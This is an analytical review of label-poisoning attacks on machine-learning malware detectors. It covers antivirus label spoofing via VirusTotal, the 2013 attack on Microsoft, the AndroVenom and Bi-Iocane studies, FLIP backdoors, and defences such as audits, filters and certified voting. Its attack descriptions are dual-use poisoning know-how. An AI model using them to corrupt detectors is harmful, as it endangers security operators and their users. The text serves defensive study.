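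An attacker can also do the reverse and add a recognisable fragment of malware to a harmless program. Lan and colleagues, who coined the term "label spoofing", use it only for this case. They point out that the engines correctly recognise the fragment. But the fragment never runs, so the program is still harmless and the label "malicious" is wrong.

A detector trained on the altered file learns the wrong class for the original as well. The attack fails if φ clearly records the alteration, because the detector can then learn to associate the alteration with malware and still classify the original correctly.

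If a labeller calls a file malicious once t engines flag it, defamation should be easier than evasion. To defame a program that no engine flags, an attacker has to trigger t engines. To get malware labelled harmless when d engines flag it, the attacker has to silence d − t + 1 of them. With t = 5 and d = 52, that means triggering 5 engines or silencing 48. The gap is even wider for data sets such as EMBER2024, which accept a file as harmless only if no engine flags it.

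### Engines that copy each other

An attacker may not need to fool t engines separately if some of them copy the rest. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicly tested for such copying in early 2010. *On the way to better testing*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that the idea came from a German computer magazine, which had asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for one clean file and then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

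Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them. Ten days after it began uploading the files, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten. Kaspersky blamed cheap product tests that use huge collections of unchecked files. In such a test, a product that correctly passes a clean file looks bad if its competitors have flagged it, so companies have a reason to copy each other's detections.

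ESET, an antivirus company whose product had flagged none of the files, disputed how much the test proved. Its research team's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) objects that several companies had flagged only one or two files. At least one company's online scanner had called them all "suspicious" rather than malicious. Kaspersky accepted that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files. The ten files without false detections could have shown how often heuristics alone raised an alarm, but Kaspersky gave no separate result for them.

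Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without adding any false detections. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier and gave few details.

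These tests support the claim that false verdicts spread between companies, but they do not show that every later detection was a copy. Zhu and colleagues later found that some engines' verdicts tend to follow those of others, which suggests that the problem persisted. An attacker who fools one respected engine may therefore get past a threshold of several engines.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

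The best-documented attack on shared antivirus labels hit Microsoft in March 2013. Jia and Batchelder (2013), both of Microsoft, report that someone poisoned the company's automated systems with hundreds of clean files crafted to contain fragments of detection patterns from Microsoft and other companies. A day later, the systems issued three incorrect detections that affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

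*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of conference slides, traces the false detections to about 300 crafted files that the attacker sent through VirusTotal between 6 March and 12 April. Many antivirus companies passed the files on to each other and added detections for them. Microsoft's automation took an altered file for disguised malware and created a signature from the file's clean code. That signature also matched legitimate software.

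Batchelder later told Reuters that customers had called to complain because Microsoft's product had quarantined a piece of printer code. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carried the Reuters report, also has accounts from Avast, which found many doctored network drivers, and AVG, which received waves of bad samples, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. Kaspersky said that a similar attack in November 2012 had made its products flag files from the gaming platform Steam and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru.

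Four competing companies reported files designed to cause false alarms, and Microsoft described the mechanism in detail. But the attack Microsoft described worked through automatic signature generation, and Jia and Batchelder did not report that anyone had poisoned a classifier trained on labelled examples. The case shows that outsiders can mislead a company's labelling process and harm its customers, which is the first half of a label-spoofing attack on a learned detector.

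### The allegation against Kaspersky

Nobody has publicly established who carried out these attacks. In the Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (August 2015) reported that two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said the attacks were meant to gain market share and punish companies that copied Kaspersky's detections, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of them.

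According to these former employees, Kaspersky's engineers altered common software to look infected and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. This resembles what happened to Microsoft. But the two employees, who remained anonymous, refused to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the attack on the printer code.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had never run a secret campaign against competitors. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with 20 harmless files, which it had made public afterwards and shared with journalists. It also said that antivirus companies had met privately in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

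The allegation that Kaspersky ran a secret campaign remains unproven. The public test shows that the company knew how false labels could spread, but not that it secretly spread them. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not convinced Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. He also questioned the timing of the allegation, given worsening relations between Russia and the United States.

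### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

A later incident is often cited as a real case of poisoning a malware detector. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in MITRE ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020) credited the report to Christiaan Beek and the threat research team at the security company McAfee.

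AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an investigation into an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The investigators concluded that someone had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to produce variants of one original file. Some variants could not run, but antivirus companies still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

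MITRE ATLAS goes further, stating that most of the variants would not run and that they poisoned the data set that learned models use to identify this family. Neither MITRE ATLAS nor AVID names an affected model or reports a change in any model's accuracy. There is good evidence for the uploads and the antivirus labels, but not for damage to a learned detector. Neither entry establishes why someone uploaded the files.

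It is also unclear whether the labels were wrong. A ransomware program that cannot run does no harm, but an analyst might reasonably still label it malware because of its origin. If that label is right, such files may help the operator. Košťál and Jureček found that adding correctly labelled variants of malware generally made their detector harder to evade.

### AndroVenom and Android apps

In a March 2026 journal article, Lan and colleagues separately tested both halves of an attack on a learned detector. Their attack, AndroVenom, takes a harmless Android app and adds a small file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. It puts the file in a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore.

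They first checked whether this reverses labels on VirusTotal. They uploaded 160 altered apps, and every one was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps they uploaded after unpacking and reassembling them without adding anything, so the added file, not the reassembly, must have caused the alarms. Thirteen detections are enough to meet most thresholds researchers use, but not a rule that requires half the engines to flag an app.

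To avoid contaminating public data further, Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning. They used about 40,000 apps, split evenly between malware and harmless apps, and trained on 80% of them. In the tests of general damage, they chose harmless training apps at random and labelled them malicious. The detectors used the feature extractors Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan. MaMaDroid summarises sequences of calls to Android functions, and MalScan analyses how an app's functions call one another. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

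| Features and learning method | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

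The study's main result is that poisoning 1% of the training set can reduce performance by 15% at low false-positive rates. But of these five detectors, four lost between 1.3 and 3.6 percentage points, and the neural network lost 11.6. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points. The damage therefore depended heavily on the learning method and the cut-off.

The small losses are also hard to distinguish from chance. Each test set contained only about 4,000 harmless apps, so a false-positive limit of 0.1% allowed four false positives, and the scores of a few apps determined the cut-off. Over ten splits of the data, the results for most detectors had a standard deviation of several points. The losses from mislabelling 10% and 20% of the training set are more convincing, but reaching 20% requires giving wrong labels to about two fifths of the harmless apps.

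The simulation also gave the attacker the full effect of a flipped label, because it relabelled apps directly. A real attacker would upload altered copies, and the correctly labelled originals from the Google Play store could offset some of the damage.

### Defaming one app

Lan and colleagues also tried to make the detector classify a single app, TikTok, as malware. They generated slightly different versions of TikTok's feature list, labelled them malicious and added them to the training set. Five versions made up 0.015% of the training data. The table shows how often the detector then flagged the real TikTok app.

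| Features and learning method | 5 versions, 1% false positives | 5 versions, 0.1% false positives | 100 versions, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five wrong labels were nearly always enough for the attack to succeed at the looser cut-off. At the stricter cut-off, which is closer to what many malware detectors need, the same attack failed completely on two detectors. The support vector machine never flagged TikTok at that cut-off, even with 1,000 mislabelled versions. The attack changed the overall detection rate little at a false-positive rate of 1%, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy at that setting could miss it.

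The 0.015% result is real, but it covers only one app, TikTok, and the researchers changed lists of features instead of building altered copies of the app and having antivirus engines scan them. A modified copy of an app also loses its original digital signature, the developer's cryptographic proof that nobody has changed it. Lan and colleagues say antivirus companies could use these signatures to recognise some legitimate apps.

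AndroVenom also requires the attacker to know which part of an app the detector's feature extractor ignores, and an operator could start examining that part. Yang and colleagues make this criticism and add that AndroVenom can only make harmless apps look malicious. They designed their own attack, Bi-Iocane, to work in both directions without relying on a known blind spot.

### Bi-Iocane and Windows programs

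In Bi-Iocane, published by Yang and colleagues in September 2026, the attacker knows nothing about the detector's features, learning method or training data, but can repeatedly scan files with the antivirus engines that supply the training labels. The attacker finds a small change that reverses the label of a chosen program, then makes many near-copies of the altered program and uploads them to make a detector trained on these files misclassify the original, unchanged program.

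They tested this on 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious, with 13 antivirus engines as labellers. They trained eight detectors on inputs ranging from file statistics and raw bytes to images made from a program's bytes. Malware got past individual engines in 91% of attempts on average. They also found a way to make 10 of the 13 engines flag harmless files as malicious, which worked on 86% of files on average across those 10. Counting the other three engines as failures would reduce that average to 66%.

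The main poisoning test had 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 harmless. The table shows how often the eight detectors misclassified them. One set of labels came from Microsoft Defender alone. The other combined all 13 engines and counted a file as malicious if any of them flagged it.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data per target | Total share poisoned | Success with one engine | Success with 13 engines |
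|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The poisoned detectors remained almost as accurate on ordinary files, with their average F₁ score falling by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%. Existing defences only partly removed the effects of Bi-Iocane and AndroVenom.

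Bi-Iocane is much better evidence than FLIP, the label-only backdoor, that an attacker can succeed with little knowledge of the detector. FLIP's attacker had to study the training images to decide which labels to change, whereas Bi-Iocane's attacker makes near-copies of the target program, which resemble it under almost any choice of features. Bi-Iocane's attacker still needs to know in detail how the antivirus engines respond, but can learn this by scanning files.

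An attacker who can't influence labels has no equally easy method, because correctly labelled near-copies of malware only teach the detector to recognise that malware. StingRay, which used correctly labelled apps, succeeded only 3% of the time when the attacker knew a fifth of the features. At 0.06% per target and with 13 engines, Bi-Iocane got malware past the detectors 96.66% of the time without the attacker knowing any features. These figures suggest that the label attack is more effective, but they don't measure the exact advantage of wrong labels because the data sets and detectors differ.

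However, the 0.06% figure covers only the files aimed at one target program. Across all 60 targets, the attacker had poisoned 3.711% of the training set. Files aimed at one target may have affected how the detector classified another, so the main test doesn't show what poisoning only 0.06% of the training set would achieve.

Yang and colleagues also targeted two individual programs, the ransomware WannaCry and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misclassified each target, whether the labels came from one engine or from 13. With five poisoned files, half the detectors missed WannaCry. A total poisoning rate of about 0.06% can therefore be enough, but the evidence comes from only two programs.

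### One engine compared with thirteen

At the highest poisoning rate, using 13 engines instead of one lowered the attacker's success rate from 97.92% to 92.08%, or from 470 to 442 of the 480 pairings of target and detector. The difference was larger with fewer poisoned files but never exceeded 12 percentage points.

Most of the drop at the highest rate came from defamation, where success fell from 97.47% to 87.50%, compared with a fall from 98.36% to 96.66% for evasion. Yang and colleagues suggest that harmless programs needed more added material when the attacker tried to trigger many engines. This would have made the altered files look less like the originals to the detector, weakening the effect of the wrong labels.

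This comparison leaves out much of the difficulty of fooling 13 engines. The targets' altered versions already had the wrong labels when the poisoning tests began, so the success rates only cover what happened after the attacker had fooled the labellers. The rates for getting malware past each engine ranged from 82.75% to 99.26%. If the engines' responses were independent, the chance of getting a file past all 13 would be the product of these rates, only about 28%. Engines often share detections, so the true chance could be higher, but it is probably well below the chance of fooling Microsoft Defender alone.

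Requiring more than one detection would make defamation harder and evasion easier. The poisoning tests used only the one-detection rule, so they don't show how much protection a higher threshold would give.

### What happened on VirusTotal

Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered programs of each kind to VirusTotal. The average number of detections for the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.90. This average is enough to label a typical altered program malicious under most common thresholds, including the five detections that EMBER2024 requires if the engines are unrelated. The result supports defamation as a practical threat, although an average doesn't show whether every program crossed a given threshold.

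For malware, the attack reduced the average from 52.40 detections to 29.43. A file with 29 detections is still malicious under almost every rule in common use, although an operator who required detections from half of 70 engines might label it harmless. The test therefore did not show that an attacker can get malware labelled harmless on VirusTotal in most realistic settings.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could extend the attack to more engines. They estimate that changes for about 70 engines would affect only 0.063% of a file, little enough to leave the detector's features nearly unchanged. The estimate assumes that the changes for the remaining engines are just as small and don't interfere with one another. VirusTotal's query limits prevented a full test.

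### Getting the files into a training set

Both studies assume that the operator collects the attacker's files. Two of the crafted files that Microsoft investigated in 2013 reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia explain that antivirus companies had passed files to aggregators, which shared them with testers. The two files show that this route exists, but Microsoft had counted about 2,300 crafted files by then.

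A large data set may include only a small share of what an attacker uploads. EMBER2024 took 50,500 files a week, while VirusTotal was receiving over seven million new files a week in late 2021. If files were selected at random, about one upload in 140 would enter the data set, so an attacker would need roughly 14,000 uploads to get 100 files in. But Joyce and colleagues skipped near-duplicates, so most of Bi-Iocane's near-copies might not have qualified.

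The wrong label also has to last until the operator records it. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the verdicts, and engines might have corrected their mistakes by then. The engines might also have copied mistakes from each other, as the 2010 test suggests. If so, waiting would help an attacker who wanted a harmless program labelled as malware.

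## Finding and limiting wrong labels

The fourth premise is that wrong labels are hard to notice. An operator can look for them by testing the finished detector or by checking the labels directly. How well either method works depends on how many labels the attacker changed and whether the attacker also supplied the files.

### Why a good test score proves little

Operators usually take a detector's test labels from the same labeller as its training labels. Suppose an attacker causes the labeller to mislabel one kind of file, which makes up 2% of both the training and test sets. A detector that has learned this mistake and makes no others scores 100%, while one that classifies every file correctly scores 98%. An operator comparing the two would choose the poisoned detector.

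Test accuracy is a poor way to detect a targeted attack, even when every test label is correct. Yang and colleagues drew Bi-Iocane's 60 targets from a test set of about 48,000 files, so misclassifying all 60 would lower accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. A detector's performance can vary by more than that for other reasons. One of the eight detectors, which reads a program's sequence of instructions, had an F₁ score of 93.48% without poisoning. When the attack used labels from Microsoft Defender, the detector's F₁ score averaged slightly higher, at 94.10% across the five poisoning rates, with a standard deviation of 1.62 points.

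### The odds of a random audit

An operator can instead draw some labels at random and have an expert check them. If a share ρ of the labels is bad, a check of n labels finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

| Share of bad labels | Chance that checking 1,000 finds one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 14% | About 20,000 |
| 0.06% | 45% | About 5,000 |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | About 300 |

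The five mislabelled versions of TikTok in the AndroVenom experiments have the lowest rate. At ten minutes a file, 20,000 checks would take one analyst nearly two working years. An audit of reasonable size can therefore expose an attack on a detector's overall accuracy, but will probably miss an attack on one program.

These odds also assume that the expert recognises a bad label and that honest labels contain no mistakes. Ordinary errors can hide the few that an attacker caused, as they would have in the SafeAtlas-VL review.

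An operator who knows which programs an attacker might target can make better use of the same 1,000 checks by examining the 20 training files most similar to each of 50 important programs. This would probably expose a cluster of mislabelled copies around any of the 50, but it would not help protect other programs.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Software can check every label if it has a rule for what looks wrong. A common rule is to compare each training example with the k others most similar to it, and delete the example if most of those have a different label. This assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class and that most of the labels on those similar examples are correct.

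An attacker who uploads many near-copies of one program breaks the second assumption, because the copies become each other's neighbours. Suppose k is 11, the copies are mislabelled, and the files around them are correctly labelled. With five copies, each has four mislabelled neighbours and seven correctly labelled ones, so the rule deletes all five. With seven copies, each has six mislabelled neighbours out of eleven, so the rule keeps all seven. The rule may then delete the correctly labelled original, since most of its neighbours have the other label.

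Raising k to 201 would expose groups of up to 101 copies. But it would also delete correctly labelled groups of that size that lie among files of the other class, such as the first samples of a new malware family that resembles ordinary software.

AndroVenom tests this defence, Deep KNN, against 100 mislabelled versions of TikTok. It tries values of k from 1 to 15 and finds that 3 and 11 work best. The table gives results for k = 11 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

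| Features and learning method | TikTok flagged, no defence | TikTok flagged, Deep KNN | Malware caught, no defence | Malware caught, Deep KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 80% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

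Deep KNN seems to have protected TikTok on three detectors, but two of them missed about nine tenths of all malware because the defence had deleted unpoisoned training data. Even when the training set contained no poison, the defence cut the MaMaDroid detector's detection rate from 58.9% to 12.1%. At the looser false-positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded every time on both random forests and the boosted trees.

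When the attacker mislabelled 10% of the harmless training apps at random, Deep KNN raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20% and lowered the boosted trees' rate by about as much.

### Deleting labels that a model finds implausible

Another approach trains a detector on the suspect data, then deletes the examples whose recorded labels disagree most with its predictions. This assumes the detector has not learned the wrong labels too well.

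The earlier example of 100 identical malicious files shows how that assumption fails. With one file mislabelled, the detector scores them all at 0.99. The loss, a measure of how badly a label fits the prediction, is 4.6 for the wrong label and 0.01 for each correct one, so the wrong label stands out. With 51 files mislabelled, the score falls to 0.49. The loss is then 0.67 for each wrong label and 0.71 for each correct one, so the operator would delete the correct labels first. This kind of filter works best on wrong labels that have had little effect on the detector.

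Yang and colleagues tested six defences against Bi-Iocane at its highest poisoning rate. Five were filters that deleted the most suspicious-looking 5% of each class. One filter used each file's loss, and others used its distance from the centre of its class or statistical traces of a backdoor. The sixth defence had several models vote.

With labels from 13 antivirus engines, the attack succeeded 92.08% of the time without a defence and 82.14% of the time against the strongest defence, the loss filter. (The published rates for the eight detectors average 82.92%, slightly above the reported 82.14%.) The loss filter helped most on a detector that turns programs into images, where it cut the success rate from 100% to 55%. On two other detectors, the attack succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it.

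The filters' 5% cut was large enough to delete every poisoned file, because poisoned files made up only about 3.7% of the training set, split roughly evenly between the two classes. The filters failed because they ranked too many unpoisoned files as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. The same cut on EMBER2024 would delete about 131,000 files.

This test was also harder than an attack on one program, since the attacker had 60 targets and 100 poisoned files for each. The results don't show how the filters would handle five files aimed at one target.

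### Auditing labels with features that don't depend on them

Dey and Islam asked in October 2026 whether such defences fail because they use the wrong test or because they apply it to the wrong features. They studied FLIP, the backdoor made only of changed labels, with 1,500 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 mislabelled. Many defences look for bad labels in the internal features of a network trained on those same labels, so training has already adjusted the features to fit the mistakes.

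The experiment kept the labels and the neighbour test fixed and changed only the features used to measure similarity. Each version's score was the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, features from the poisoned network scored 0.546. Features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never been trained on these labels, scored 0.967. Features from a network with the same design as the poisoned one, but trained on correct labels, scored 0.995. An operator could not use this last version because it requires the correct labels, but it shows that fitting the wrong labels had made the poisoned network's features worse.

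After each audit, the suspicious images were deleted and the classifier was retrained. The best audit averaged each class's DINOv2 features and flagged images closer to another class's average than to their own. The table compares it with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's designers recommend, which uses the poisoned network's features.

| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
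|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The defences differ widely in how many correctly labelled images they delete. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, the class-average audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE 8,555 and a loss filter 14,382. In the dog attack, the audit had to delete 2,082 and the loss filter 29,393, while SPECTRE failed to catch 90% even after deleting half of every class.

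The difference between the two attacks comes from how much the classes overlap. No truck in the training set had mostly deer among its nearest neighbours, so every truck relabelled as a deer stood out. But 265 dogs looked enough like cats to pass the neighbour test with a "cat" label. Two other attacks on overlapping classes also still succeeded about 24% of the time after the audit.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe classifier. On the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, and the class-average audit scored 0.951. Dey and Islam then used each method to delete the same number of images and retrained the classifier. The attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. The detection score reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, but an operator deletes only those at the top.

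Attackers may also adapt to an audit. When the attacker in the dog experiment chose flips that would look ordinary to the class-average audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. But these flips also made the attack much weaker. Success rates ranged from 14% to 24% after deletion and retraining, and were only four or five points higher without deletion. An attacker who has to avoid an audit therefore gives up most of the backdoor's effect, even if the audit finds few of the flips. This attacker did not redesign the whole attack around the audit, so a more thorough one might do better.

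The study covers one image collection, and DINOv2 is unusually well suited to it. A neighbour test with its features classifies 96.3% of these images correctly. An operator may not have an equally good public model for malware.

Features that don't depend on labels are also not enough when the attacker supplies the files. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan all compute such features, yet Deep KNN did badly with all three. FLIP's attacker adds no images, so correctly labelled images surround most of the images whose labels it flips. In label spoofing, the attacker adds files that are neighbours of one another.

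### Checking where a label came from

An operator can also examine how a label arose, including how strongly the labellers agreed. Using several labellers assumes that they don't all make the same mistake, but antivirus engines often share mistakes. A data set that kept only files with either no detections or more than 40 would exclude most of the altered files from Bi-Iocane and AndroVenom, whose average counts on VirusTotal fell between those limits. It would also lose much of the newest malware, which few engines recognise at first.

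Yang and colleagues recommend checking disputed files by other means, such as running them in a sandbox or having an analyst inspect them, instead of discarding them. These include files on which antivirus engines disagree, files with a detection count near the threshold and files whose label has suddenly changed. A sandbox gives a more independent label than another antivirus engine, because changing the bytes that a signature matches need not change what the program does. But some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox.

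Waiting for verdicts to settle assumes that engines correct their mistakes before other engines copy them. Waiting discards no files, but a detector that uses only labels at least 90 days old learns about new malware three months late.

Yang and colleagues also recommend recording who submitted each file and separating public uploads from trusted collections. An operator who discovers one crafted file can then find everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain. However, the recorded source may not identify the attacker, because attackers can open new accounts, and the crafted files of 2013 reached a testing laboratory through companies that shared samples in good faith. Excluding unknown submitters would remove many honest files, including malware submitted by its first victims.

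A limit on near-copies, such as EMBER2024's, would counter Bi-Iocane's method more directly, because each of the method's variants differs from the altered program by only one small modification. The attacker could make the copies more varied, but they would then resemble the target less and have less influence on how the detector classifies it. The limit also removes legitimate samples, since successive versions of a program and members of a malware family are often near-copies. Yang and colleagues did not test the attack against duplicate filtering, checks on a file's source or later rescans.

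Finally, an operator can keep a small trusted set of files that analysts have labelled by hand, and store it where outsiders cannot change it. The set may work best as a list of programs that the detector must get right. Before releasing a retrained detector, the operator runs it on these programs and investigates every changed verdict. This discards no training data and would expose an attack on TikTok or WannaCry if they were on the list. The operator has to guess the targets, however, because a trusted set of 1,000 random files would have almost no chance of including a particular one.

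### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences limit how much a given number of corruptions can change a model's predictions, without trying to find the bad labels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part according to that example's content alone, so adding an example cannot move the others.

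Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 51 models classify a file, and 35 vote "malicious" and 16 "harmless". Each corruption can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap of 19 by two. After nine corruptions the result is still at least 26 to 25 for "malicious". In general, no attack can change the result with fewer corruptions than about half the gap.

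The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it covers an attacker who uses the whole budget on one target. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the detector without poisoning.

Splitting the training data deletes no clean data, but it lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small share. Levine and Feizi's classifier correctly labelled 70.2% of CIFAR-10 test images with 50 parts and 55.7% with 250.

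If the attacker can change only labels, the operator can trust the inputs and do much better. All the models can share features learned from the full set of images without using labels, and each model needs only the labels in its own part of the data. This let Levine and Feizi divide CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts and still classify 89.0% of test images correctly. The table shows the largest number of corruptions for which at least half the test images were guaranteed to stay correctly classified.

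| Data set | Training images | Insertions or deletions | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 9 | 392 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 20 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers over 40 times as many label flips as insertions. These numbers measure how many changes the defences can provably withstand, not how many an attack needs, so they do not show that a flip does less harm. The gap comes mostly from what the operator can trust, which is also why flips did less damage than replacements to Blanc's randomised classifiers.

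The larger guarantee suits an operator who collects files from vetted sources but worries about dishonest annotators. Label spoofing adds files as well as wrong labels, so only the smaller guarantee applies to it.

The sixth defence that Yang and colleagues tried on Bi-Iocane was this kind of voting, with five parts. Five votes can guarantee a result against at most two corruptions, and the attacker had 100 files per target. The attack's 86.38% success rate therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it doesn't show how well a version with hundreds of parts would work.

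### Guarantees from random labels

Another certified defence deliberately adds random mistakes to the labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier and recording its prediction for one test input. They imagine repeating this for all possible random flips and take the majority prediction. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly changes the mix of noisy training sets, so the majority prediction stays the same if the majority is large.

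If a share p of these classifiers gives the majority answer in a two-class problem, it cannot change as long as the number of flipped labels r satisfies

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.99, this guarantees the answer against 19 flips when q is 40%, but against none when q is 10%. More noise hides the attacker's changes better but makes a 99% majority harder to reach.

Training a classifier for every possible set of noisy labels would be impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a lower bound on p directly. On CIFAR-10, their method guaranteed that at least half the test images would stay correctly classified after 175 label flips. Levine and Feizi's method gave the same guarantee for more than twice as many flips.

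They also show how exposed an ordinary classifier can be, using one trained on 1,800 labelled photographs to distinguish dogs from fish. For more than 99% of test images, an attacker targeting that image alone could change its classification by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 labels, or 1.3%. With smoothing, 81.3% of test images were guaranteed to stay correctly classified after any 23 flips.

### Newer bounds

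Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that one wrong label can always change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand.

For two classes, their simplest model adds up a contribution from each training label and classifies the input by the sign of the total. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the total changes by twice that amount. If four labels contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 10. Flipping the label contributing 4 leaves 2, and flipping the one contributing 3 as well leaves −4, so the attacker needs two flips to change the classification. Always flipping the label with the largest remaining contribution is the best attack, which makes the exact number of flips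 needed easy to compute.

With this method, a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 was certified to classify some test images correctly even if 1,000 labels, or 2%, were flipped. Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500 flips. Another model had a median guarantee of 219 flips when the data was divided into ten parts but only 173 with 1,000 parts, so dividing the data more finely can weaken the guarantee. Both medians are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of model. The new guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which ordinary networks only approximate.

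Guarantees against insertions have also improved, though they remain much smaller. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. It also trains 32 models on each part of the data and averages their outputs. Together, these changes kept 51.8% of CIFAR-10 test images certifiably correct after 18 insertions or deletions, twice Levine and Feizi's nine. The second round would not help a detector that only separates harmful from harmless inputs, because its models already choose between two classes.

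*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses training methods that limit how much any one example can affect the model. Its guarantees can cover an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input, as a backdoor attack requires. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they don't show how much accuracy a malware detector would lose at the false-positive rates it needs.
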